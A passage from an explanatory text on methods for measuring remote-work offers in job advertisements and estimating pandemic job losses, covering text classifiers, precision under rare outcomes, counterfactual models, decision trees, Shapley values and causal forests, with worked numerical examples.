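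4. They took DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on books and Wikipedia, and trained it further on 900,000 unlabelled passages from advertisements. They hid 15% of the words and had the model guess them, so that it learned how employers write.
5. They then trained it on the human labels. With some labels from an earlier trial, there were about 30,000.
6. The finished model gives each passage a probability, and anything above 0.5 counts as an offer of remote work. One such passage is enough for the whole advertisement to count.

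The cutoff in step 6 hardly matters, because only 1.2% of passages scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The rule that one flagged passage is enough is riskier, since a single mistake misclassifies the whole advertisement. Most of the flagged US advertisements from 2021 contained just one flagged passage. The researchers found this reassuring, because it suggests that the model does not repeat the same mistake throughout an advertisement. But an advertisement flagged because of one stray error would also have only one.

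### Why keyword lists went wrong in the pandemic

Earlier researchers mostly searched advertisements for phrases such as "work from home", "remote" and "home office". This method wrongly flags a company whose nurses "work from home care facilities" and a British employer that asks for a Home Office work permit. It also misses offers of remote work that are worded unexpectedly. A keyword list misclassified 16% of the 4,050 passages that Hansen and colleagues held back for testing.

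The error rate of keyword searches rose with the pandemic, which distorts the measured change over time. A constant error rate would do little harm, as with the classifier for tweets about job loss. After early 2020, many advertisements included a form field such as "work from home allowed?", and the answer was often no. A keyword search finds the phrase in the question and counts the job as remote.

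Here is a made-up job board with 1,000 advertisements a year, where the keyword list finds every real offer.

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements that offer remote work | 30 | 80 |
| Advertisements with the question, answered "no" | 0 | 300 |
| Other false matches | 40 | 40 |
| Share that is remote, by keyword | 7% | 42% |
| True share | 3% | 8% |

The true share rose by 5 percentage points and the keyword share by 35. If the board later hides the question whenever the answer is no, the keyword share drops to 12%, even though no employer has changed its policy.

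Something similar happened in the US data. The share of jobs identified as remote by keyword surged at the start of the pandemic, peaked in early 2021 and fell sharply over the rest of that year. The share identified by the trained model rose modestly in spring 2020 and then kept growing. The model's series shows no abrupt change towards the end of 2022, when three large job boards changed their layout. Between 2019 and 2022, remote work grew fastest in food preparation and serving according to the keywords, but in computing and mathematical jobs according to the model.

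The researchers also tried a keyword list with a negation rule, which ignores a keyword if a word such as "not" appears in the three words before it, or if "no" or "not" appears in the two words after it. The rule handles "Work from home allowed? No" but not "Work from home allowed for this role? No". It would also reject a real offer such as "No commute, fully remote". Adding the rule reduced the error rate from 16% to 12%, but it also reduced the share of real offers found from 81% to 74%.

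### What 98% accuracy means for a rare feature

Hansen and colleagues report that their model is 98% accurate. That would be weak evidence that it can identify remote jobs if remote work were as rare in the test passages as in ordinary advertisements. About 3.5% of US advertisements offered remote work in 2019, so a program that labeled every advertisement "not remote" would have been about 96.5% accurate without finding any remote jobs.

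The test set was much harder than that. Because the researchers had deliberately picked passages about remote work, 28% of the test passages were offers, and always answering "no" would have been only 72% accurate. The model's 98% is therefore a good result, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged passages in real advertisements are correct. The researchers calculated that share, the precision, as

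precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

where π is the share of passages that offer remote work, R is the share of those offers that the model finds, and F is the share of other passages that it flags by mistake. They set π at 2.27%. Their results imply that F is about 1.3%.

| | Test set | 100,000 passages from real advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Offers of remote work | 1,134 | 2,270 |
| Offers found (97%) | 1,100 | 2,202 |
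| Other passages | 2,916 | 97,730 |
| Flagged by mistake (about 1.3%) | 38 | 1,290 |
| Precision | 97% | 63% |

By this calculation, more than a third of the flagged passages in real advertisements are errors, but the true share is probably lower. The formula corrects for how rare offers of remote work are, but not for the difficulty of the test, which included many passages chosen to be confusing. Most passages in a real advertisement are about duties or pensions, and the model should rarely mistake those for an offer of remote work.

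The figures for New Zealand support this. In 2019 the model flagged only 0.9% of advertisements there. If it had wrongly flagged 1.3% of all passages, it would have flagged at least about 1.3% of advertisements, even if no employer had offered remote work.

The 2.27% is also questionable because it is the share of passages that the model flagged. If 2.27% of passages were real offers and the model made mistakes at the assumed rate, it would have flagged about 3.5%. As with the job-loss tweets, having people check a random sample of the flagged passages would fix this.

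A second check would be to label some recent advertisements, because the labelled passages end in the third quarter of 2021 and the results run to June 2026. The error rate was about 2% in nearly every year the researchers tested, but employers may have changed how they write about remote work since 2021, for example as they called staff back to the office.

### Small model or large one

The researchers compared their model with four much larger ones from OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude), which they accessed in July 2026. They gave these written instructions but no labelled examples. They also tested logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here weighed individual words without their context. The precision column uses the calculation above for real advertisements.

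| Method | Errors in test set | Share of offers found | Precision in real advertisements | Cost per million passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues' model | 2% | 97% | 63% | $2.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 98% | 55% | $1,350 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3% | 93% | 55% | $994 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 94% | 52% | $283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 97% | 48% | $436 |
| Logistic regression with negation | 8% | 83% | 28% | not given |
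| Keyword list with negation | 12% | 74% | 21% | not given |
| Keyword list | 16% | 81% | 11% | not given |

The cost difference is decisive for a project of this size. Computing cost $45 for training the small model, which took 15 hours, and about $9,600 for the whole project. GPT-5.5 would have cost about $4.6 million at the listed price.

The small model's lead in precision is less certain. It amounts to about 16 fewer false alarms than GPT-5.5 raised on the 2,916 test passages that were not offers. The instructions also differed, since the human readers were asked whether a passage explicitly offered the right to work remotely, while the large models were asked only whether it mentioned the possibility. A large model that followed its instructions correctly would therefore flag some passages that the readers had rejected. Given the readers' question and a few examples, the large models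 might have done as well as the small model or better.

For a small study, the large models may be the better choice. Reading 20,000 advertisements, or about 120,000 passages, with GPT-5.5 would cost about $160, much less than paying people to label thousands of passages for training. But companies withdraw old models, so other researchers may not be able to repeat the work, whereas anyone can download DistilBERT and keep it.

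Researchers who train their own model need fewer labels than Hansen and colleagues collected. With 500 labels the error rate was 11.2%, hardly better than the keyword list with negation. It fell to about 4% with 3,000 labels and 2.2% with 20,000, and did not improve with more.

### Remote work in five countries

A country with many office vacancies will advertise more remote work than one with many shop vacancies, even if employers in both offer it equally often for the same jobs. To remove this difference from the comparison, Hansen and colleagues weighted each country's advertisements to match the mix of occupations in US advertisements in 2024.

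| Share of advertisements that offer remote work | 2019, US mix | 2025, US mix | 2025, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.2% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2.4% | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| Canada | 1.3% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Australia | 1.1% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| New Zealand | 0.8% | 5.9% | 5.8% |

Reweighting cut the gap between the UK and the US in 2025 from 6.6 points to 5.0, so differences in the mix of jobs account for about a quarter of the gap. The rest may reflect differences in what employers allow, or British employers may be more likely to mention it in advertisements.

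For following one country over time, it is better to weight occupations by that country's own 2019 mix. Weighted this way, the share of US advertisements offering remote work in 2025 is 11.8%, compared with 9.5% unweighted. US advertisements must therefore have shifted towards occupations that seldom offer remote work, which hid part of the change in employers' behaviour.

On average across the five countries, the share of advertisements offering remote work roughly doubled between February and April 2020. In the UK it rose from about 6% in mid-2020 to over 14% in 2023 and nearly 17% in June 2026. The share of employed people working remotely fell after spring 2020, as many returned to their workplaces. The two trends can differ because lockdown sent existing staff home temporarily, while advertisements describe what employers offer in future jobs.

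Advertisements also often fail to mention remote work. Hansen and colleagues matched 6,426 US employers to the Flex Index, a separate record of companies' stated policies. The typical "fully flexible" company mentioned remote work in only 26% of its advertisements in 2025, compared with 1% for the typical company that required staff on site. The measure therefore ranks employers sensibly but understates how many jobs allow remote work. It agrees with government surveys on which occupations have the most remote work, with a correlation of 0.93 in the closest comparison.

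### Jobs that can be done at home and jobs that are

In spring 2020, economists wanted to know how many people could keep working through a lockdown. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) used O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, to rule out occupations whose workers, for example, spend every day outdoors. Dingel and Neiman concluded that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely at home. These jobs tend to be better paid and account for 46% of all wages, according to the published version, *How many jobs can be done at home?* (2020).

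The rating is a kind of exposure score, so comparing it with the advertisements provides a rare test of how well such a score predicts what employers do. Hansen and colleagues made this comparison for US advertisements in 2025.

| Dingel and Neiman's rating | Average share of advertisements offering remote work | Range across occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Can be done at home | 16% | 0.05% to 59% |
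| Cannot be done at home | 4% | 0% to 38% |

The rating is good at separating occupations with a lot of remote work from those with little. When the researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how often employers offered remote work in 2023–2025, jobs rated as possible at home made up 95% of advertisements in the top group and 4% in the bottom one. But it is a poor guide to how much remote work an occupation has. Some ratings are also wrong. Travel agents are rated as unable to work from home, yet about a third of advertisements for them offered remote work both before and after the pandemic. Kindergarten teachers are rated as able to work from home. They can teach by video, and many had to in 2020, but schools abandoned the arrangement as soon as they could.

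The rating is even less useful for predicting what a particular employer will do. Across 75,590 US firms, the share of a firm's advertisements for jobs rated as possible to do at home explained only 20% of the variation in how often it offered remote work. The aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin each offered it in about half of their management advertisements in 2022. By 2025, Lockheed Martin offered it in nearly all its management advertisements and Boeing in about 10%.

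Companies that offer remote work in one occupation also tend to offer it in others. Firms that had offered remote work in a given job offered it in 13% of their other advertisements for occupations that supposedly cannot be done at home, compared with 1.2% for firms that had not. The researchers concluded that remote work is largely a company policy. Another possible reason is that some companies paste the same paragraph about flexible working into every advertisement, including those for jobs where it cannot apply. Given the Flex Index comparison, this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some of the more surprising offers.

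### The hiring collapse of 2020

Researchers used job advertisements to track the pandemic's effect on hiring well before anyone had a good measure of remote work. Forsythe, Kahn and colleagues found that new US advertisements fell by 44% between February and April 2020, as Arthur (2021) notes in *Studying the UK Job Market During the COVID-19 Crisis*. Advertisements fell for both essential and non-essential jobs, and in states with different lockdown policies.

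Counting only new advertisements exaggerates the fall in demand for workers, because employers also have older ones still open. *An algorithm for predicting job vacancies using online job postings in Australia* reports that Krumel and colleagues found a smaller but still large fall in the total number of open advertisements. Suppose employers post 200 advertisements a week and each stays open for five weeks, so 1,000 are open at any time. If new postings drop by 44% to 112, the number open after one week is 1,000 − 200 + 112 = 912, a fall of only 9%. The total can also mislead in a recovery. If postings return to 200 a week but employers now need seven weeks to fill each job, 1,400 will be open, even though employers are posting no more than before. Krumel and colleagues found that longer searches were the main reason total US advertisements rose between mid-2020 and May 2021.

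For the UK, Arthur downloaded 4.7 million advertisements from the job board Reed.co.uk, covering two years to January 2021. New advertisements began to fall on 16 March 2020, when the prime minister advised against non-essential contact, a week before the national lockdown. They were 60–70% lower in the first weeks of lockdown. From 16 March 2020 to 10 January 2021, employers posted 42.5% fewer advertisements than in the same period a year earlier.

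The data also contained sudden spikes unrelated to the economy. On 13 May 2020, about 20,000 extra advertisements appeared because the Department for Work and Pensions had copied vacancies over from its own job site. Some businesses were allowed to reopen that day, so the spike looked like a response to the new rules. Arthur removed the department's advertisements and those of a health service agency that had done the same.

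Reed's data did not include each job's industry, so Arthur had to infer it from the text. He first tried topic modelling, in which software groups documents by the words they share, without preset categories. The groups changed whenever he adjusted the settings. He then chose 48 categories himself, collected clear examples of each by searching job titles, and trained a classifier on them. It was 92% accurate on held-back examples, but those were also clear cases, so it probably did worse on ordinary advertisements. It classified batches of 200 identical advertisements for trainee driving instructors as delivery jobs, which created a false jump in delivery work at the end of each month.

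Hotel vacancies collapsed and were still less than half their earlier level when the data ended. Training schemes for new graduates also shrank sharply and recovered slowly, while advertisements for nurses and care workers increased. Arthur had expected employers to hire more delivery drivers during lockdown, but advertisements for them fell at first and passed their earlier level only after restrictions eased. Employers seem to have cut costs before they began hiring.

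In *Large-Scale Assessment of Labour Market Dynamics in China during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023) analysed 400 million Chinese job advertisements and 2 billion job searches from late 2019 to mid-2021. They split job titles into words, kept 1,159 that were informative about the work, and used software to group titles with similar words. From the last quarter of 2019 to the last quarter of 2020, advertisements for white-collar jobs rose by 18.3% and those for blue-collar jobs fell by 60%. Advertisements for factory jobs fell by 80%, while those for courier jobs fell by only 17%.

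The searches showed where people wanted to work. The researchers compared each searcher's location with the city named in the search or on the page they clicked, and found over 200 million searches for work in another city. Interest shifted from the largest cities to smaller ones and from north to south. Because advertising by the search engine could change the number of searches, the researchers measured each city's attractiveness relative to other cities. They did not make a similar correction for the advertisements. Chinese exports were growing strongly by late 2020, so some of the 80% fall probably reflects factories recruiting in other ways.

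### Duplicates, gaps and advertisements that lead to no hire

The same vacancy often appears on several websites. A University of Virginia team compared Lightcast's data for one region with data from the National Labor Exchange, a non-profit network that receives advertisements directly from employers. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) reports that in that comparison Lightcast had 24% more advertisements, but 29% of them were duplicates, compared with 6% for the Exchange. Lightcast therefore had fewer distinct advertisements, about 88 for every 94 in the Exchange's data. The comparison dates from 2019, and Lightcast may have improved since.

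Duplicate advertisements distort the share of remote jobs only if employers duplicate remote jobs more or less often than others. Suppose 10 out of 100 jobs are remote, and employers advertise each remote job in three cities because the recruit could live in any of them. The data would then contain 30 remote advertisements out of 120, or 25% instead of 10%. Researchers can check for this by counting identical texts from the same employer only once, as *The short-term impact of the 2020 pandemic lockdown on employment in Greece* did, although this also removes separate vacancies with the same text.

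Compared with JOLTS, the official US survey of vacancies, Lightcast also has too few jobs in restaurants, construction and public administration and too many in finance, healthcare and education. Hansen and colleagues' weights do not correct for this, because they come from the same online advertisements. Restaurants and building sites rarely offer remote work, so the share of all US vacancies that offer it is probably lower than 9.9%. Weights from JOLTS would help, but JOLTS does not break vacancies down by occupation.

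The reweighting also relies on Lightcast's software to identify each job's occupation. Hansen and colleagues describe errors in the data as very rare, but the Virginia team's report cites independent researchers who found the fields for occupation, education and experience less than 80% accurate. If the software sometimes labels advertisements for programmers as advertisements for shop assistants, shop work will appear to offer more remote jobs than it does. A researcher should check a sample of the labels before relying on differences between narrow occupations.

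Counts of advertisements are less reliable than shares. Lightcast keeps adding websites to its list, so its total can grow when hiring does not, which is why Hansen and colleagues did not analyse the number of advertisements. Arthur avoided the problem by using a single website, Reed, but employers might have moved to or from it for their own reasons. Such moves could not explain a 60% fall within weeks, though they might explain a slow drift over two years.

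One job advertisement may represent ten vacancies or none, and the data do not record whether anyone was hired or on what terms. Researchers need data on people to find out who got or lost a job. New vacancies also differ from existing jobs. In 2025 Americans did about a quarter of their full workdays at home or elsewhere away from the workplace, but only about 10% of advertisements offered remote work. These figures measure different things, so neither can substitute for the other.

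## Estimating who lost work because of the pandemic

Surveys and payroll records show who was out of work in spring 2020, but some of those people would have lost their jobs even without the pandemic. Estimating the pandemic's effect therefore requires a counterfactual. Researchers usually build one from a group that the event did not reach, but in 2020 there was no such group because the virus and the closures affected almost every employer within weeks.

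Comparing hard-hit workers with less affected ones shows how much more the pandemic hurt the first group, but not its total effect on employment. If restaurants cut 50% of their staff and banks cut 5%, difference-in-differences gives an effect of 45 percentage points and leaves out any effect the pandemic had on banks. The method suited the Paycheck Protection Program because a size limit kept many larger firms from borrowing, so they could serve as a comparison group. The pandemic left no similar group of unexposed firms.

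Researchers have taken three approaches to estimating who lost work because of the pandemic. Some predicted losses from what each job involves. Others trained a model on data from earlier years to estimate what employment in 2020 would have looked like without the pandemic. A third group looked for the kinds of people who lost work most often, without estimating the total.

### Predicting losses from what each job involves

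Three weeks before the official figures for April 2020 came out, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2020) predicted in *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* which US jobs were at risk. They used no data on actual layoffs.

1. They started from the 332 work activities that O\*NET, the US database of occupations, uses to describe jobs. Four of the researchers separately judged whether people could do each activity at home, and an activity counted as remote if at least three of them agreed.
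2. The share of an occupation's activities that people can do at home is its Remote Labor Index. Credit analysts score 1 and locksmiths score 0.
3. They averaged the index across the occupations in each industry, weighted by employment, to get the industry's remote share, r.
4. The US government had no definitive list of essential industries, so they used Italy's to estimate each industry's essential share, e.
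5. Work stops if it is neither essential nor possible at home, so the fall in supply is (1 − e) × (1 − r).
6. For the fall in demand, they took a 2006 forecast by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, of how spending would change in a flu pandemic as severe as that of 1918.
7. An industry loses whichever is larger, the fall in supply or the fall in demand. An occupation's loss is the average for the industries that employ it.

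Step 7 takes the larger of the two falls instead of adding them, because a restaurant that can serve 30 of its usual 100 meals but has customers for only 20 will sell 20. The table applies the steps to an invented town of 1,000 jobs, with real forecasts only in the demand column.

| Industry | Jobs | Essential share | Remote share | Fall in supply | Fall in demand | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
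| Restaurants | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 70% | 80% | 80 |
| Factories | 200 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% | 10% | 80 |
| Buses | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0% | 67% | 67 |
| Banks | 600 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The town has 227 jobs at risk, or 23%. For the whole United States, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that 36% of workers had non-essential jobs, 56% could not work from home, and 21% were in both groups. Adding the fall in demand raised the share of jobs at risk to 24%.

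The risk of losing work because of the pandemic was 42% in the lowest-paid quarter of workers, 24% and 21% in the middle two, and 7% in the highest-paid. The paper's introduction gives 38% and 6% for the lowest-paid and highest-paid quarters, but only the figures above, from its results table, average about 24%.

Multiplying the two shares in step 5 assumes that remote-capable jobs are spread evenly between the essential and non-essential parts of an industry. The researchers found almost no correlation between the two shares across industries (0.03), which is reassuring but does not test the assumption within individual industries.

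### Checking the prediction against April 2020

| Measure | Fall |
|---|---|
| Predicted jobs at risk | 24% |
| People paid by ADP's clients, mid-February to late April | 21% |
| Jobs on US payrolls, January to April | 14% |
| US employment rate, three studies | 11–13% |

The last row comes from the systematic review *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on employment and inequalities*. The prediction was well above the official figure and close to the ADP figure, which probably overstated the loss.

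One reason is that the method counts lost work, and employers do not cut jobs in proportion to it. An accountant who can do half of her tasks at home counts as half a lost job, although her employer will probably keep her. Demand may also have held up better than the 2006 forecast implied. In that forecast, restaurants and hotels lost 80% of their customers, whereas the wider leisure and hospitality industry cut 47% of its jobs in April. The Congressional Budget Office itself called its estimates "extremely rough" because it based them loosely on Hong Kong's experience of SARS, an earlier coronavirus.

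Other choices should have made the prediction too low. The method scores shop assistants at 0.63 for remote work, which the researchers considered a mistake. It assumes that accountants at a steel plant can keep working when the steelworkers cannot come in. It also leaves out knock-on effects, such as laid-off workers spending less. Job losses were still below 24%, so the errors that inflated the prediction were probably larger.

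The method was better at ranking workers by their risk of job loss than at estimating the total number of jobs lost. In ADP's records, employment fell 37% among the lowest-paid fifth of workers and nearly 10% among the highest-paid fifth, close to the predictions for the bottom and top quarters. In a new crisis, the method could therefore reliably identify which workers need help first, but its estimate of total job losses would be less reliable.

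### Training a model on normal years

A researcher with several years of records can train a model on what usually happens and use its prediction for 2020 as the counterfactual. Dueñas, Ortiz and colleagues (2021) did this with Colombian customs records in *Assessing the Impact of COVID-19 on Trade*. They predicted whether a firm that exported in a given month would export again in the same month a year later. This measures firms' survival in exporting rather than employment, but the method would be the same with workers in place of firms. For April, the steps were as follows.

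1. Take the firms that exported in April 2018 and train a model to predict, from features such as size, products and destinations, which of them exported again in April 2019.
2. Apply the model to the firms that exported in April 2019. Its predictions for April 2020 describe a year without a pandemic, because the training data contained none. The researchers call this model "shock unaware".
3. Train a "shock aware" model on what firms did in April 2020, adding the COVID-19 cases, deaths and restrictions in each destination country. The researchers trained it five times, each time on 80% of the firms, and used it to predict the other 20%, so that no firm's prediction came from a model that had already learned its outcome.
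4. Subtract the shock-unaware prediction from the shock-aware one to get the estimated effect on each firm.

Comparing April with April also removes seasonal swings.

The researchers tested six kinds of model and chose a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which drops variables of little use. They found that the pandemic reduced the average firm's chance of exporting by nearly 20 percentage points in April 2020 and by less in the following months. Small exporters of goods such as footwear and textiles suffered most, while food exporters were little affected.

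The paper also reports a 44% fall for April and May, and a 100% fall for the worst-hit group. These figures appear to be differences between logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when they are small. If so, the actual falls were about 36% and 63%.

To check the method, Dueñas and colleagues ran a placebo test, which means testing for an effect where there should be none. They applied the method to January to March 2020, before Colombia's lockdown had time to affect employment, and the two models' predictions were almost identical.

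Here is how the same check might look for jobs, using invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people who had work in February.

| Still employed in April | 2019 (placebo) | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from earlier years | 950 | 952 |
| Actual | 946 | 800 |
| Estimated effect | −4 | −152 |

The method was off by 4 jobs in a normal year, so an estimated loss of 152 jobs is believable, but an estimated loss of 5 would not be.

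This version compares the prediction with what happened, whereas Dueñas and colleagues compared two predictions. They did so because a firm either exports or does not, while a prediction is a probability. This matters when estimating an effect for each firm. For an average effect, the actual share of firms that kept exporting would work equally well, and using it would remove the assumption that both models make similar errors, which the researchers admit they cannot test.

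The estimated effects for single firms are unreliable. Given one firm that kept exporting in April and one that stopped, the shock-unaware model would rate the first as more likely to export only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Averages over many firms are more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out.

The counterfactual repeats the conditions of the normal years used for training, so the method attributes to the pandemic anything else that was new in spring 2020. A placebo test on January to March cannot rule out other causes that began in April.

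A model trained before 2020 is a poor guide to who lost work in the pandemic. EconoFact's *Unequal Employment Impacts of COVID-19* found that, for some groups, job losses in 2020 differed markedly from those in the 2008 recession. Aid targeted with a model trained on that recession would have gone to some of the wrong people.

### Searching for vulnerable groups with decision trees

*Impacts of the COVID‐19 outbreak on older‐age cohorts in European Labor Markets* (Celbiş, Wong and colleagues, 2023) examines which kinds of older workers lost their jobs early in the pandemic. It uses the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which covers people aged 50 and over. Interviewers had asked many of them about their work and health just before the outbreak, and phoned them in summer 2020 to ask what had happened since.

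The software builds a decision tree by picking, at each step, the yes-or-no question that best separates people who lost their jobs from people who kept them. It measures a group's impurity as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share who lost their jobs. Impurity is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 if everyone had the same outcome.

Suppose 50 of 100 workers lost their jobs, and the question is whether they work in the public sector.

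| | Workers | Lost job | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Public sector | 40 | 8 | 0.32 |
| Private sector | 60 | 42 | 0.42 |

The average impurity after the split, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.38, which is 0.12 lower than before the split. The software compares this reduction with the reduction from every other possible question.

Celbiş and colleagues found that the most useful first question was whether someone worked in the public sector. The tree predicted that public employees would keep their jobs unless their health had been fair or poor. It predicted job loss for private-sector and self-employed workers in places where visits to shops and leisure venues had dropped by more than about 31%, according to Google's phone location data. The researchers also trained a random forest and a boosted model, in which each new tree is built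 to correct the errors of the previous ones. In the random forest, hotel and restaurant workers had the highest predicted risk of job loss.

The evidence for the small groups is limited. The phone interviews covered 57,559 people, according to *Digitally Savvy at the Home Office*, but most people over 50 are not in work and many answers were missing, so Celbiş and colleagues had usable data on only 1,549 workers, of whom 260 had lost their jobs. The researchers built the models on 520 people. Public employees in poor health made up 4% of the sample, or about 20 people at most.

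The tree was right for 69.8% of the people held back for testing, compared with half for guessing. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers' code kept drawing new random splits of the data until it produced a tree that beat 50% and used more than one question. A fairer procedure is to draw, say, 100 splits and report the range of results.

The boosted model looks even weaker. Its test error was 0.645, but the paper does not name the measure. If this is the share of wrong answers, a coin toss would have done better. If it is log loss, a common measure for predicted probabilities, giving everybody a 50% chance would have scored 0.693, only slightly worse.

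### Shapley values

A forest of decision trees is too complicated to read, so researchers need another way to find out why it predicted a high risk for someone. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the person's characteristics. If a model's average predicted risk of job loss is 10% and its prediction for a hotel worker over 60 is 40%, Shapley values divide the 30-point difference among characteristics such as industry and age.

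| What the model knows about the person | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Works in a hotel | 22% |
| Is over 60 | 14% |
| Both | 40% |

If the hotel job comes first, it adds 12 points and age then adds 18. If age comes first, it adds 4 points and the hotel job then adds 26. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which gives the hotel job 19 points and age 11. The two values add up to 30, the gap between this person's risk and the average.

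With more characteristics there are more orders to average over. The general formula for characteristic h is

φₕ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ g(S with h) − g(S) ]

where K is the number of characteristics, S is any set of them that leaves out h, and g(S) is the average prediction when the model knows only the characteristics in S. With 40 characteristics, each value is an average over about 550 billion sets, so software usually finds a shortcut or takes a sample.

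In Celbiş and colleagues' boosted model, the characteristics that raised predicted risk included working outside the public sector, living where visits to shops and workplaces had fallen most, being older, being a woman, and working in a hotel or restaurant.

### Reading importance as cause

Shapley values explain a model's prediction. They explain the job loss itself only if the model has captured the real causes, which the calculation doesn't check. Celbiş and colleagues argue that their findings are causal because the survey recorded people's characteristics before the pandemic and their job losses afterwards. This order of events means that losing a job in April couldn't have changed someone's education or industry, but a confounder could still explain the link between those characteristics and job loss.

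Furlough schemes can confound the estimated effect of strict government rules, because the index of strictness has one value per country and everyone in a country also shares the same scheme. If countries with strict rules also had less generous schemes, the model would attribute to the rules job losses that better furlough pay would have prevented. The researcher needs data from more countries or a measure of the schemes themselves, since adding more people from the same countries would not help.

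For some variables, even the timing argument fails. The survey asked about doctor's visits since the outbreak, and somebody who has just lost a job has more time to see a doctor. Visits to workplaces are a clearer case, because people stop going to work when they lose their jobs. A fall in workplace visits will therefore predict job loss in a model even if every layoff had some other cause.

Public employment, industry and education are closely related, so the importance a model assigns to each can shift when the researcher redraws the sample or drops one of them. Before calling a characteristic important, a researcher should refit the model on many random samples and check that the characteristic's rank stays stable.

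### Rare outcomes

Only 17% of the 1,549 workers had lost their jobs, so a model could look accurate without identifying any of them, as with remote jobs in advertisements. To prevent this, Celbiş and colleagues kept all 260 job losers and randomly drew 260 of the workers who had kept their jobs, so each outcome made up half of the data. Balancing the data this way makes a tree easier to read, but it discards the other 1,029 workers who kept their jobs and inflates every predicted risk.

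The risks are easy to correct by converting them to odds, the chance of losing a job divided by the chance of keeping it.

1. A predicted risk of 70% in the balanced sample means odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33.
2. The full sample has 260 job losers and 1,289 others, whereas the balanced sample has equal numbers, so the odds shrink by a factor of 260 / 1,289 = 0.20.
3. The corrected odds are 0.47, which is a risk of 32%.

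Without the correction, an official might conclude that seven in ten such workers lost their jobs, when the data suggest about three in ten. Training on everybody, with more weight on those who lost their jobs, would avoid discarding data, but the estimated risks would need the same correction.

### Causal forests

The trees above predict an outcome, while a causal forest estimates how an effect differs between people. The two methods can therefore identify quite different people. In this made-up example, each worker who lost a job is matched with a similar worker who kept theirs.

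| Earnings a year later | Lost job | Match who kept job | Effect of job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked at a high-paying firm | €30,000 | €42,000 | −€12,000 |
| Worked at a low-paying firm | €22,000 | €24,000 | −€2,000 |

A causal tree splits the data where the effects of job loss differ most. Here it separates people by how well their firms paid, because those from high-paying firms lost six times as much as those from low-paying firms. A tree that predicts earnings after job loss would instead single out people from low-paying firms, since they end up with the least. A causal forest combines many causal trees, each grown on a random subset of the data. Each tree usually chooses its splits with half of its data and estimates the effects with the other half, because using the same data for both would exaggerate the differences.

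Gulyas and Pytka (2019), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Earnings Losses After Job Displacement*, combined this with difference-in-differences and applied it to three decades of Austrian records. In the 2024 version of their paper, a quarter of workers who lost their jobs saw their wages fall by 30%, and another quarter lost nothing or gained. Wage changes depended most on how much more the old employer had paid than other firms, because workers from generous firms tended to move to ones with ordinary pay. Age mattered most for whether workers had a job at all.

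*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2026) also found large average losses in Sweden. It compared people whose workplace had closed with matched workers. Annual earnings fell by 24% at first, and about a third of the loss remained ten years later.

These studies estimate the cost of losing a job for people who lost one, not which people lost a job because of the pandemic. Matching works well for ordinary layoffs because many similar workers are unaffected. In spring 2020, the matched workers might have been on short hours or reduced pay, which would make the estimated cost of losing a job too small.

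### Losses by sex, race, age and education

Household surveys can show which groups lost the most work without a model, but not why. *Determinants of Disparities in Covid-19 Job Losses* (Montenovo, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used the Current Population Survey to compare employment in April and May 2020 with February. Employment fell most among Hispanic people, younger workers, and people with a high school diploma or some college education. All groups regained some jobs between April and May.

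The recovery was uneven. In June, Black and Latino workers held about 12% fewer jobs than in February, and white workers held 7.5% fewer, according to the Carsey School of Public Policy's *The Inequities of Job Loss and Recovery Amid the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Black and Latino unemployment was still higher in June than white unemployment had been in April, the worst month. Women had higher unemployment than men throughout.

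These figures understate job losses because of the CPS's furlough error. The gaps between groups are also inaccurate if the error was more common for some groups than for others.

In Europe, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that people aged 20–24 were more than twice as likely to have a job end as people aged 45–49. Between the end of 2019 and early 2021, the employment rate fell by about 2 percentage points for native-born people and almost 4.5 points for people born outside the EU. *Long COVID*, which analysed phone surveys in developing countries, found larger job losses among women, city workers and people with less education. The gap between women and men lasted into 2021.

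| | Household surveys | Celbiş and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women lost more | Being a woman raised predicted risk |
| Education | Workers without a degree lost more in the US, and the less educated in developing countries | Less educated people born before about 1955 had the highest risk |
| Age | The young lost most | Older people had a higher risk |
| Race or origin | Hispanic and Black workers in the US and non-EU-born workers in Europe lost more | Not among the main factors |

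The two kinds of evidence agree on sex and education, which gives the models some support. They conflict on age because everyone in SHARE was at least 50, so the models could compare a 65-year-old with someone in their fifties but not with anyone younger. In Germany, unemployment rose less among people aged 55 and over than among younger people, according to *COVID-19 and the ageing workforce*. A government that relied on the models alone might have directed its help away from the young, who needed it most.

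Job losses among older workers may also take longer to appear. Brugiavini, Buia and Simonetti (2024) cite CPS research showing that by spring 2022, US employment rates had recovered in every age group under 65 but not among people aged 65 and over, because more of them had retired. A study that ends in summer 2020 cannot show whether a layoff was temporary or the start of an early retirement.

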